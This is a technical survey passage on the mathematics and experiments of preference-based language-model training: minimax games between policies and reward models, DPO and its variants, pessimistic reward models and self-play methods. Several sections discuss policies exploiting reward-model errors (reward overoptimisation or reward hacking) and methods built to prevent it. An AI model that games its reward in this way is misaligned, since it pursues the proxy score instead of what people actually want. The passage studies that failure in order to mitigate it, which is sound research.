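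Results that do not depend on starting near a solution need a stronger condition on the follower. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) analyses the case where the leader's problem can have any smooth shape but the follower's must be concave. The leader takes smaller steps than the follower and tries to reach a point where its worst-case loss is nearly flat, with a slope of at most ε. If the follower's objective is strongly concave (it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), the number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε² with exact gradients and 1/ε⁴ with gradients estimated from samples. If the objective is only concave, these rates become 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁸. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by 4 in the best case and by 256 in the worst.

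Jia's method comes close to meeting this condition. The policy is the leader, and the reward model is the follower, which takes several gradient steps after each policy step. In the experiments, the reward model was a linear layer on a frozen language model. For a fixed policy, the reward model's objective is convex in that layer's weights, which is the equivalent condition for a follower that minimises. This may help explain why the method worked, but the theorem assumes a fixed objective, and the method's comparisons and baseline change from round to round. A reward model with all its layers trained would not meet the condition.

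The theory is harder to apply to methods that learn from demonstrations. In the likelihood derivation, the policy is the follower and should adapt fully to each reward. In practice, developers often put more emphasis on training the critic. Fanconi and colleagues update the critic three times for each policy update, and on mathematics problems RARO gives the critic's loss eight times the weight of the policy's. These choices are meant to prevent a weak critic, but the convergence theorems do not justify them.

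### Remedies and their ablations

Replay buffers address forgetting. RARO draws half of the critic's training pairs from the current policy's answers and half from a store of all earlier ones. Without the store, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic labelled every pair a tie, which ended the policy's progress. This is the clearest evidence that a single stabilising technique can prevent a collapse. The smaller gains that Ma and colleagues got by mixing in older responses are consistent with it. However, a buffer does not stop rotation. In the two-response game the reward model learns only one number, so forgetting is not a problem, and older responses would merely delay its reaction to the policy.

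Extra discriminator steps address a critic that lags behind the policy. Fanconi and colleagues combine them with a 250-step warm-up that trains only the critic and a buffer of the 50 most recent batches. They did not test the three separately, so their results don't show which helped. Cai and colleagues varied the balance between the policy and the critic on poetry by changing the policy's share of the combined loss. The validation score was 66.2 with a share of one third, 68.8 with two thirds and 64.0 with four fifths. These differences are small and don't suggest that the critic should always have more weight.

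RARO uses paired comparisons and a tie option to address uninformative critics. The comparisons made the policy's reward less variable, and after about 150 steps the critic labeled around 70% of pairs as ties. Ties are useful only if the critic still distinguishes some responses. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning, it labeled every pair a tie, so every response in a group received the same reward and the policy had nothing to learn from.

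Reward clipping limits the influence of an overconfident discriminator. A reward based on the log-odds has no upper limit. It is 2.2 when the discriminator is 90% sure that a response is good and 9.2 when it is 99.99% sure. Fanconi and colleagues tested several limits with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, keeping their other techniques in place. Accuracy was 58% with a limit of ±5, 52% with ±10 and 58% without any limit. Clipping therefore seems to add little to the other techniques. One likely reason is that their version of GRPO already rescales the rewards within each group.

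Another experiment varied the number of responses sampled for each prompt, which affects the noise in the policy's gradient. Accuracy rose from 53% with four responses to 58% with eight, and was about the same with sixteen (57%).

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* retrains the reward model from scratch in every round, which removes what it learned from earlier policies. The reward model that was instead carried over between rounds failed in the third. Its adaptation to policies that no longer existed could explain the failure, but overfitting could explain it equally well, because the model had trained repeatedly on the same 20,000 demonstrations. Training a carried-over model on new demonstrations in each round would distinguish the two explanations. Restarting the policy can also help. Wolf and colleagues found this the most reliable option in iterated RLHF.

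Regularising both players addresses rotation most directly, as the xy game shows, but the ablations provide little evidence of this effect. When *Adversarial Preference Optimization* removed the preference loss, its reward model was already too poor to use in the first round. No cycle could have started by then, so the reward model failed because it had learned the wrong thing. In Jia's experiments, the reward model also failed to learn without the preference loss. For the policy, RARO uses a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001, and Cai and colleagues did not report varying it. None of these ablations removes each player's penalty in turn and checks whether the two models start to cycle.

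### Evidence from recent training runs

Daskalakis and colleagues write that training on min-max problems in deep learning is often unstable, oscillating or diverging. Several recent language-model runs were more stable. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues trained student models with up to 14 billion parameters against a continually updated discriminator for thousands of steps without a collapse, although the answers gradually became longer. RARO's rewards were steady on Countdown and mathematics. Fanconi and colleagues' runs were generally stable when the critic gave one score per response.

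These results show that joint training of language models does not always break down. They also fit the xy example, where the players diverge without penalties and converge with them. But the successful runs had the advantage of starting from capable models that already wrote fluent text, and many of their tasks had a single correct answer. On poetry, which has no single correct answer, the validation score of RARO's 7-billion-parameter model rose overall but oscillated along with its training rewards. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the oscillation was harmful instability or reflected the many different ways to write a good poem.

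Most of the runs were also short. Fanconi and colleagues trained for 400 adversarial steps on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Jia for 300 rounds on 7-billion-parameter models, and *Adversarial Preference Optimization* for at most three rounds. RARO without its replay buffer began to oscillate severely only at about step 300, so runs this short could end before a similar problem appeared. Cai's and Fanconi's teams also both reported the version of each model that did best on validation data, which hides any later decline.

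A decline that looks like a failure of adversarial training can have another cause. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy was lower with a 3-billion-parameter model (49.7%) than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one (54.4%), and the larger model got worse as training continued. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer checker followed the same pattern, falling from 57.7% to 53.5%, although its reward never changed. Cai and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the probabilities computed during training and those used to generate text.

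## Replacing the game with a single minimisation

Joint training is hard partly because each model keeps changing the other's objective. Developers can avoid this problem if they can compute one model's best response to any version of the other. They then substitute that response into the objective and train only the other model, on a single loss.

### The policy's best response

When the reward model r is fixed and the policy pays a KL penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. Moving a little probability onto a response y changes the penalised score at the rate

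r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β.

If this rate were higher for one response than for another, the policy could gain by shifting probability between them. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same for every response to a prompt. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, this gives

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

which is also the formula behind the likelihood of a demonstration. Rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

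r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this equation in 2023. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the intractable term β log Z(x) cancels and the preference loss becomes a loss on the policy:

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ].

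Minimising this loss fits a reward and finds its best policy in one step. The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, a score gap of 1, and the reference policy produces both equally often. With β = 1, the DPO policy also favours A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it favours A by odds of e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

### Pessimism as a supervised loss

DPO has no second player and is not pessimistic about responses missing from the data. Liu and colleagues apply the same substitution to their penalised objective, which is

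max over π, min over r: η[ J(π, r) − J(base, r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r).

They first swap the order of the players, so that the policy responds to the reward model. The policy's highest penalised score under r is then the average of β log Z(x) over prompts, which leaves

min over r: η( E[ β log Z(x) ] − J(base, r) ) + L(r).

Writing r in terms of its best policy turns J(base, r) into the average of β log(π_r/π_ref) over the baseline's responses, plus the same average of β log Z(x). The two log Z terms cancel. Apart from a constant, the result is

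min over π: L_DPO(π) + ηβ E_base[ −log π(y | x) ].

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. When the preferred responses serve as the baseline, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) amounts to DPO plus supervised learning on those responses. This term adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes their log-probabilities.

### What the swap requires

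The derivation is valid only if the order of the players makes no difference. The proof requires the class of reward models to be compact and "convex-like". A class is convex-like if, for any two of its reward models and any weighted average of their objective values, it contains a third that does no worse than the average against every policy at once. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy this, because averaging the weights averages the scores.

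Solving the swapped problem can produce a policy with a poor worst case, as the two reward models from the earlier table show. A brief answer scores 3 under r₁ and 1 under r₂, and a long one scores 0 and 2. If the class contains only these two models and no averages of them, the reward player, moving first, picks r₂, and the policy responds with long answers. These score 0 under r₁, whereas a policy that gives brief and long answers equally often would score 1.5 under either model.

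If the reward player can average rewards, it chooses the mix under which both answers score 1.5. Every policy then earns the same reward, so writing only long answers is still a best response. The KL penalty makes the best response unique, and Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the policy from the swapped problem also solves the original one.

Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally meet the convexity condition, because the average of two networks' scores is usually not the output of any network of the same size. For implicit rewards, averaging means finding a policy whose probability for each whole response is proportional to the geometric mean of two other policies' probabilities, and a language model may be unable to represent that policy. Liu and colleagues note that the class of all Lipschitz functions, whose slope has a fixed limit, meets the condition, so a very flexible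 network might come close to meeting it.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider the condition unrealistic for language models. They prove that without it, DPO plus a supervised loss has no guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover one good policy. The loss may still work well in practice without the condition, but the theory of the pessimism game does not explain why.

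### A response that DPO leaves open

The example with responses a, b and c shows what the supervised term adds. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, which a won against b. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so the DPO loss is

log( 1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β ).

This is zero whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is not. A policy that always answers a is therefore optimal, but so is one that answers a and c with probability 0.5 each. The second policy has an average true reward of 0.5, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.675. RPO adds −ηβ log π(a), so only the first policy is optimal.

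The DPO loss allows the bad solution without favouring it. If each response had its own adjustable logit (the number that a softmax turns into a probability), gradient descent would raise a's logit, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged. Once a's and b's logits had each moved by 1, c's probability would have fallen from 10% to 7%. But a language model computes all its probabilities with the same weights, so an update that separates a from b can also raise c's probability.

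Minimising the DPO loss can also lower the probability of the preferred response. If the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% while the rejected one falls from 10% to 1%, the loss still decreases, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared. For any single comparison, changing β alters only the size of DPO's gradient, while adding the supervised term also changes its direction.

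### Tests of the combined loss

Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters, keeping the other training settings the same. They trained the Mistral model on comparisons for about 60,000 prompts and the Gemma model on a smaller dataset, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows general instructions, measures the model's win rate against a version of GPT-4, corrected here for answer length.

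| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference policy | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO scored higher every time, usually by a small margin. In direct comparisons it beat DPO 56% and 54% of the time, but each figure comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 points.

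Liu and colleagues also found that DPO kept lowering the probability of the preferred responses during training, while RPO kept it notably higher. They take this as evidence of less overoptimisation, but it is weak evidence because RPO's supervised term directly trains the model to keep those probabilities high. Tracking a gold reward during training would have been a better test.

### Reversing the sign

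*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) extends this approach to online training, in which developers keep collecting comparisons. It fits the reward to the comparisons while also adjusting the reward's value function, which is the best score available under that reward. For a fixed dataset, it takes a pessimistic approach and pushes this value down. In online training it is optimistic and pushes the value up, so that the policy tries responses that might be good and people can compare them.

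In the derivation above, reversing the sign of η makes the supervised term lower the probability of the baseline's responses. It also removes the need for the swap, because the reward and the policy are now both chosen to maximise the same score, and two maximisations can be done in either order. This fits an earlier result that Huang and colleagues cite, which is that the optimistic online version has guarantees for general policy classes without a comparable convexity condition.

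### A stronger penalty in the same loss

χPO, a method by Huang and colleagues, keeps DPO's single loss but uses the χ²-divergence, which depends on the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. Let C(π) be the average of this ratio over the policy's own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most √C(π) times its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. The χ²-divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalising it limits how much the errors can grow.

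The KL divergence can stay small while C(π) grows large. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million times, and π gives it 10% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence is only about 1.1, but C(π) is about 10,000. A typical error of 0.01 on the reference policy's responses could become an average error of 1 on π's responses.

The χ² penalty alone does not allow DPO's substitution, because its best policy can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards cannot then be recovered from the policy. Huang and colleagues therefore keep a KL term as well, whose weight can be as small as they like. The best policy for the combined penalty satisfies

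r(x, y) = β( z + log z ) + a constant for each prompt, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

χPO puts β(z + log z) where DPO has β log z and clips the difference between the two responses. To fit a score gap of 1 with β = 0.1 while leaving the losing response's probability unchanged, DPO has to make the winner 22,000 times as probable as before. χPO has to make it only about 9 times as probable. When rewards range from 0 to R, the combined penalty lets a response become at most roughly 1 + R/β times as probable, compared with e^(R/β) under the KL penalty alone.

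With n comparisons, χPO's shortfall from a competing policy π is at most of order

V e^(2R) √( C(π) log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where V bounds the differences between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The proof needs no convexity, but it assumes that the class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The best β also depends on C(π) for the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge, C(π) replaces its square root in the bound.

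### One value function for both players

A similar substitution works for demonstrations, one token at a time. IQ-Learn, an imitation-learning method, trains a single function Q(s, a), where for language s is the text so far and a is the next token. It defines

- a value, V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a);
- a policy, π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) );
- a reward, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s'), where s' is the text after adding a.

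The policy is automatically the best response to the reward plus a bonus for randomness, which replaces the KL penalty. The discrimination game then becomes minimising V(s₀) − Σ r(s, a) over the demonstrations, where s₀ is the prompt. If V is zero at the end of a response, the expression telescopes to −Σ log π(a | s), which is the supervised fine-tuning loss.

Solving the game therefore adds nothing to fine-tuning unless the reward is constrained further, which IQ-Learn does by penalising large rewards. In 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn to language models as supervised fine-tuning with an extra term that links the values of successive tokens. A language model's logits can serve as Q. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position moves reward from the previous token to the current one without changing the policy. Supervised fine-tuning alone leaves these constants arbitrary,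 but the penalty on rewards helps to determine them.

### Best-of-n sampling as the opponent

PET, the method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keeps an explicit reward model r and needs no KL penalty to find the policy's best response. It restricts the policy player to selecting one of n responses drawn from a fixed model. Every selection rule chooses from the same n responses, so none can achieve a higher score under r than picking the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n sampling with r is therefore the exact best response within this restricted set of policies.

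Starting from an ordinary reward model, PET repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 responses to each prompt from the supervised model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw another response from the reference policy.
3. Update the reward model to lower the first response's score relative to the second's, while keeping the preference loss low.

The update does not need to account for how a new reward would change which response is selected. A tiny change in r changes the selection only when two responses have almost equal scores, so the switch barely changes the selected score. The steps are therefore ordinary stochastic gradient descent on one loss. In the experiments, the resulting reward model fitted the comparisons as well as the original. Developers then freeze the new model and train a policy on it in the usual way.

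The paper's guarantee is that best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as with any other reward, if the data cover the resulting policy. The proof assumes that the learned reward is the least favourable one for the final policy. This is true at a saddle point, but a min-max solution need not be a saddle point. In the example with only r₁ and r₂, the min-max solution pairs r₂ with long answers, although r₁ is less favourable to them. The guarantee also does not cover policies trained with PPO, which can move much further from the supervised model. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples from, while the PPO policy trained without a penalty reached 114.

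### What the PET experiments show

The main experiments used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared their summaries with human ones. The supervised model won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model used for PPO | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
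| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the policy collapsed when trained on the ordinary reward but not on the pessimistic one. The difference of more than 33 points is strong evidence that PET removed errors PPO would otherwise have exploited, even though PET trained only against best-of-n sampling.

The evidence that PET raises quality is much weaker. Its best policy is only 0.6 points ahead of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, which developers would have used anyway. Averaged over two random seeds, the win rates were 41.4% for PET and 40.5% for PPO. In direct comparisons, PET's policy beat the ordinary PPO policy 57.2% of the time but only tied with DPO (50.1%).

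In best-of-n sampling, the ordinary reward's win rate rose from 28.4% with 16 samples to 34.2% with 128, while the pessimistic reward's fell from 38.2% to 36.8%. Overoptimisation of the ordinary reward in this range should have lowered its win rate as the number of samples grew. PET's advantage here may therefore come from something other than preventing overoptimisation, such as the extra training on the supervised model's own responses.

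The researchers also compared PET with other methods on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The classifier that produced the preference labels also scored the continuations, so its score is the true reward for this task.

| Method | Win rate on summaries | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 25.6% | 89.6% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2% | 91.8% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 95.0% |
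| RPO | 34.0% | 93.5% |
| χPO (the researchers' own implementation) | 39.2% | 92.8% |
| PPO on PET's reward, no penalty | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Neither of the two theoretically motivated changes to DPO clearly improved on it. RPO did worse than DPO on both tasks, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments with larger models. χPO did about as well as DPO on summaries and worse on reviews. PET's 98.3% also looks less reliable after a second seed. The average over both was 96.1%, so the second run must have scored about 93.9%, below DPO.

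### Solving for the worst reward

Developers can also remove the other player and train only the policy if there is a formula for the least favourable reward for each policy. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) obtains such a formula by letting only the last layer of the reward model vary. Each score is then a weighted sum of the reward model's final activations for the response, and the permitted weights form an ellipsoid around the fitted ones, as in the linear analysis of Zhu and colleagues.

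Let g be the policy's average activations minus those of a set of reference responses. The lowest margin over the reference responses is

(fitted margin) − b √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ),

where b is the size of the ellipsoid and M summarises the activations in the preference data. The method, AdvPO, maximises this minus the usual KL penalty. The matrix inverse needs computing only once, and there is no ensemble to keep in memory.

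AdvPO chooses one worst-case reward for the whole policy, which is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. Suppose a policy alternates between two responses that differ from the reference by +1 and −1 on some uncertain feature. Separate penalties would lower both scores, but changing the reward on that feature to lower one score would raise the other. The average difference is zero, so AdvPO applies no penalty.

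However, the ellipsoid may be too small in some directions, because M adds up the activations of individual responses, while comparisons give information only about differences between responses. If both responses in every pair share a feature, M implies that the feature's weight is well known, even though the comparisons give no information about it.

In tests with 7-billion-parameter models and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, the gold reward eventually fell under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and used GPT-4 and human labellers to compare the policies. On summaries, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18%. On dialogue, it won 31% and lost 20%, and the rest were ties.

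Part of AdvPO's gain on summaries comes from the reference responses. AdvPO won 55% of comparisons and lost 39% against a version of PPO that also subtracted the reference responses' score, a smaller lead than it had over standard PPO. Subtracting this score from a fixed reward cannot change which policy is best, but it can make training steadier. The smaller lead is therefore a better estimate of what the worst-case reward contributes.

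### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, allow a much wider set of rewards. They start from a given "proxy" reward, such as a learned reward model, and consider every reward that has a correlation ρ with it on the reference policy's behaviour. With both rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on that behaviour, any such reward has the form

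ρ · proxy + √(1 − ρ²) · u,

where u is uncorrelated with the proxy and also has mean 0 and variance 1. The worst u gives low values wherever the policy has raised probabilities for reasons that the proxy does not explain. If m is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² is its χ²-divergence from the reference policy (here without the factor of ½ in χPO), the policy's guaranteed reward is

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − m² ).

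The reference policy scores 0. A policy that raises the average proxy reward by one standard deviation and has a χ² of 10 has a guarantee of −2.35 if ρ is 0.4 and −0.41 if ρ is 0.9. Even a strong correlation on familiar behaviour therefore gives little protection once the policy has moved away from that behaviour. The formula also shows that a worst-case reward can lead to the same kind of penalty that Huang and colleagues chose for its statistical properties.

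Removing the reward player still leaves more than one network to train, because the χ² term depends on how often the policy and the reference policy do the same thing. Liu, Sun and Zheng estimate this with a discriminator, which they retrain as the policy changes. In several of their environments, a poorly trained discriminator led to policies with much worse worst-case performance.

The language-model test used a proxy model with 70 million parameters and treated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The comparison method, ORPO, subtracts a χ² penalty from the proxy reward without solving for the worst case.

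| Method | Worst-case reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 15.97 |
| Ensemble of reward models | – | 16.12 |
| ORPO | −1.84 | 16.51 |
| Max-min method | −0.10 | 16.32 |

The max-min method did much better than ORPO on the worst-case measure, which is what it optimises, but slightly worse on the true reward. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because its penalty weight was chosen using the true reward, which developers would not have. The max-min method may have done worse on the true reward because it protects against every correlated reward, including many that don't reflect anyone's preferences.

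### Whether the KL penalty is needed

Papers on these methods disagree about the KL penalty. DPO and RPO need it because it makes the policy's best response invertible. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* argues that the penalty also makes separate pessimism unnecessary. Huang and colleagues consider it too weak, and give an example in which every β makes DPO either overoptimise or stay too close to the reference policy. The PET paper argues that it is too weak for some policies and too strict for good policies far from the reference, which it excludes.

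PET's results support the claim that such policies exist. The unpenalised policy, with a KL divergence of 114, did as well as one with a divergence of 9.2, and adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* also argues for dropping the penalty on theoretical grounds, because this removes the term KL(π ‖ π_ref)/√N from RPO's bound. For a divergence of 114 and 60,000 comparisons, that term is about 0.5. The rest of the bound is about 1,100 under the earlier assumptions, so removing the term barely tightens it.

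A stronger divergence penalty would not answer PET's objection. By Jensen's inequality, C(π) is at least e raised to the KL divergence, which is about 10^49 for PET's policy. χPO's guarantee gives no useful bound for such a policy, and a χ² penalty would exclude it even more firmly than a KL penalty does, even though the policy did not collapse.

This is probably because both divergences measure changes in probability, not errors in the reward. A policy that begins every answer with a phrase the reference policy uses once in a million has a KL divergence of about 14, even if the phrase makes no difference to quality. If the reward model generalises correctly across such changes, the data can still determine the policy's score. Coverage measures based on the class of reward models, like the one Liu and colleagues use, take this into account. Huang and colleagues say their own proof technique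 cannot use such measures.

PET's experiments do not show that the penalty is generally harmful, because they tested only one penalty weight, 0.05. A weaker penalty might have worked better with the pessimistic reward than either 0.05 or no penalty. Testing a range of weights with both reward models would show whether pessimism allows better policies or only makes the choice of weight matter less. Win rates also do not measure variety, which the penalty helps to preserve, so a policy could do well in PET's tests and still give nearly the same kind of answer every time.

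## What depends on having an explicit reward function

An explicit reward model is a separate network that scores one response at a time. A method without a reward player can still have a reward. DPO trains no reward model, but its policy defines an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Other methods have no reward at all and use a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a person prefers y to y'.

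Each of the three games uses the score for a different purpose, so each needs a different substitute.

| Game | What the score is for | Substitute from an implicit reward | Substitute without any reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Telling demonstrations from the policy's responses | Log ratio of the new policy to the previous one | A critic that picks the demonstration out of two answers |
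| Pessimism | Rating the policy as low as the comparisons allow | Log ratio fitted to the comparisons | The lowest win rate that the comparisons allow |
| Error | Finding responses that the reward model misjudges | Log ratio, although correcting it also changes a policy | Pairs on which the preference model is wrong |

The discrimination game can work without an explicit reward function, and RARO's critic does this without assigning a score. The error game depends most on an explicit reward function, because developers can retrain a separate reward model without changing the policy.

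### A policy as its own discriminator

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a version of the discrimination game with an implicit reward. In each round, the current policy π_t answers the prompts in a set of demonstrations, and a discriminator f learns to score the demonstrations above these answers. The policy then maximises f minus λ times its KL divergence from π_t. The policy that maximises this objective is proportional to π_t(y | x) · exp(f(x, y)/λ).

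Chen and colleagues allow only discriminators of the form

f(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ),

where π is a language model. The best response to this f is π itself, so training the discriminator also produces the next policy. The loss for a round is

−E[ log σ( λ log( π(y_demo | x)/π_t(y_demo | x) ) − λ log( π(y | x)/π_t(y | x) ) ) ],

where y comes from π_t. This is the DPO loss with demonstrations as winners, the policy's own responses as losers and the previous policy as the reference.

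If training minimises this loss exactly, the next policy is proportional to π_t · (p/π_t)^(1/λ), where p is the distribution of the demonstrations. In the earlier example, response A makes up 80% of the demonstrations and the policy starts at 20%. With λ = 1, one round takes the policy to 80%. With λ = 2, it moves to 50%, 67% and 74% over three rounds. With λ = 0.4, it overshoots to 99.6%, then drops to 0.8%, and the swings keep growing. Chen and colleagues prove that further training doesn't change a policy that matches the demonstrations, but this doesn't guarantee that training reaches such a policy. They recommend increasing λ as the policy approaches the demonstrations.

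SPIN is also closely related to supervised fine-tuning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two have the same expected update if SPIN uses the plain margin and samples new responses at every step. The policy's own responses then contribute nothing on average, because its probabilities always sum to 1. With the logistic loss, all pairs have equal weight at the start of a round, so the first update points in the same direction as the fine-tuning update. The two diverge only as the policy moves away from π_t.

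Those differences seem to have helped in practice. Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues written by OpenAI models. Using 50,000 of the same prompts, they raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. Further epochs of fine-tuning added less than a point. Training longer within the first round did not match the result of a second round, so refreshing the responses mattered.

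SPIN's gains may not carry over to other data. Cai and colleagues tested a nearly identical method as a baseline, running three rounds of DPO with expert answers as the preferred responses, and it did no better than fine-tuning on their tasks. The quality of the demonstrations also limits SPIN's performance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Adding comparisons and pessimism

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, apply the same substitution to the pessimism game. In the theoretical version of their method, SPAC, a critic f minimises

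J(π_t, f) − J(base, f) + λL(f),

and the policy then multiplies each response's probability by exp(f/η) and renormalises. Ji and colleagues list three drawbacks of this version. It keeps a reward model in memory, a language model can't carry out the policy update exactly, and training two models at different speeds can be unstable.

The policy update implies that f equals η log(π_{t+1}/π_t) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the critic's objective leaves one loss per round:

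η E[ log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − log( π(y_base)/π_t(y_base) ) ] + λ L_DPO(π),

where y comes from π_t, and the DPO loss uses η as its β and π_t as its reference. The first term lowers the probability of the policy's own responses relative to the baseline's, and the second fits the comparisons. One round with a very large λ amounts to DPO. With λ = 0 and preferred responses as the baseline, the method becomes SPIN. The weight on the comparisons therefore determines which game the method plays, as it did for *Adversarial Preference Optimization* and RPO.

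RPO solves a single minimisation problem and keeps the policy near the original reference. SPAC measures each step from the previous policy, so the policy can move further from the reference over many rounds. SPAC's guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from all the rounds. It bounds that policy's shortfall from the best policy by two terms, one that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of comparisons n and another that shrinks as 1/√T with the number of rounds T. The guarantee requires a λ proportional to √n, which can make training numerically unstable. In the experiments, Ji and colleagues instead set λ to 1 and put the first term of the objective inside a logistic loss, so they did not test the exact algorithm in the theorem.

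They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 60,000 comparisons and ran SPIN with the preferred responses as demonstrations. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 62.68 | 62.34 | 60.57 |
| SPAC | 63.05 | 64.35 | 64.47 |

The starting model scored 60.10 and DPO scored 61.95. SPIN lost most of its gain by the third round, which did not happen in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Ji and colleagues suspect that pessimism kept SPAC from overfitting, but SPAC also used the rejected responses, which SPIN did not. Each result comes from one random seed, and none of the benchmarks measures whether people prefer the answers.

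### How implicit rewards generalise

An implicit reward can both train a policy and rank responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open how well its policies would generalise compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. Later work has trained both kinds of reward on the same comparisons and tested them on new ones.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the difference to how each score is calculated. An explicit reward model applies a list of weights to the network's final activations, which largely reflect a response's meaning. If training raises the score of one response, it usually also raises the scores of responses with similar activations. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words. Raising the probability of "Yes" at some position can lower that of "Sure", even though the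 two words mean the same thing, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one.

Suppose every response is one token and DPO trains only the last layer, which has a separate list of weights for each token. The loss for a comparison depends only on the weights of the two tokens compared. Tokens that appear in no comparison keep their original weights, so their implicit rewards stay equal and can't be used to rank them. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if their activations resemble those of the tokens it was trained on.

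Razin and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained all the layers. In their training data, four ways of agreeing with a statement were always preferred to four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of these responses, explicit reward models were right every time, while implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. An accuracy so far below 50% means training had lowered the implicit models' scores for paraphrased agreement relative to paraphrased disagreement.

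They also trained both kinds of reward on general chat and on mathematics, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
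| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards did better when the wording changed, but implicit rewards did nearly 10 points better when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage. When the models were trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of reward performed close to chance on chat and code.

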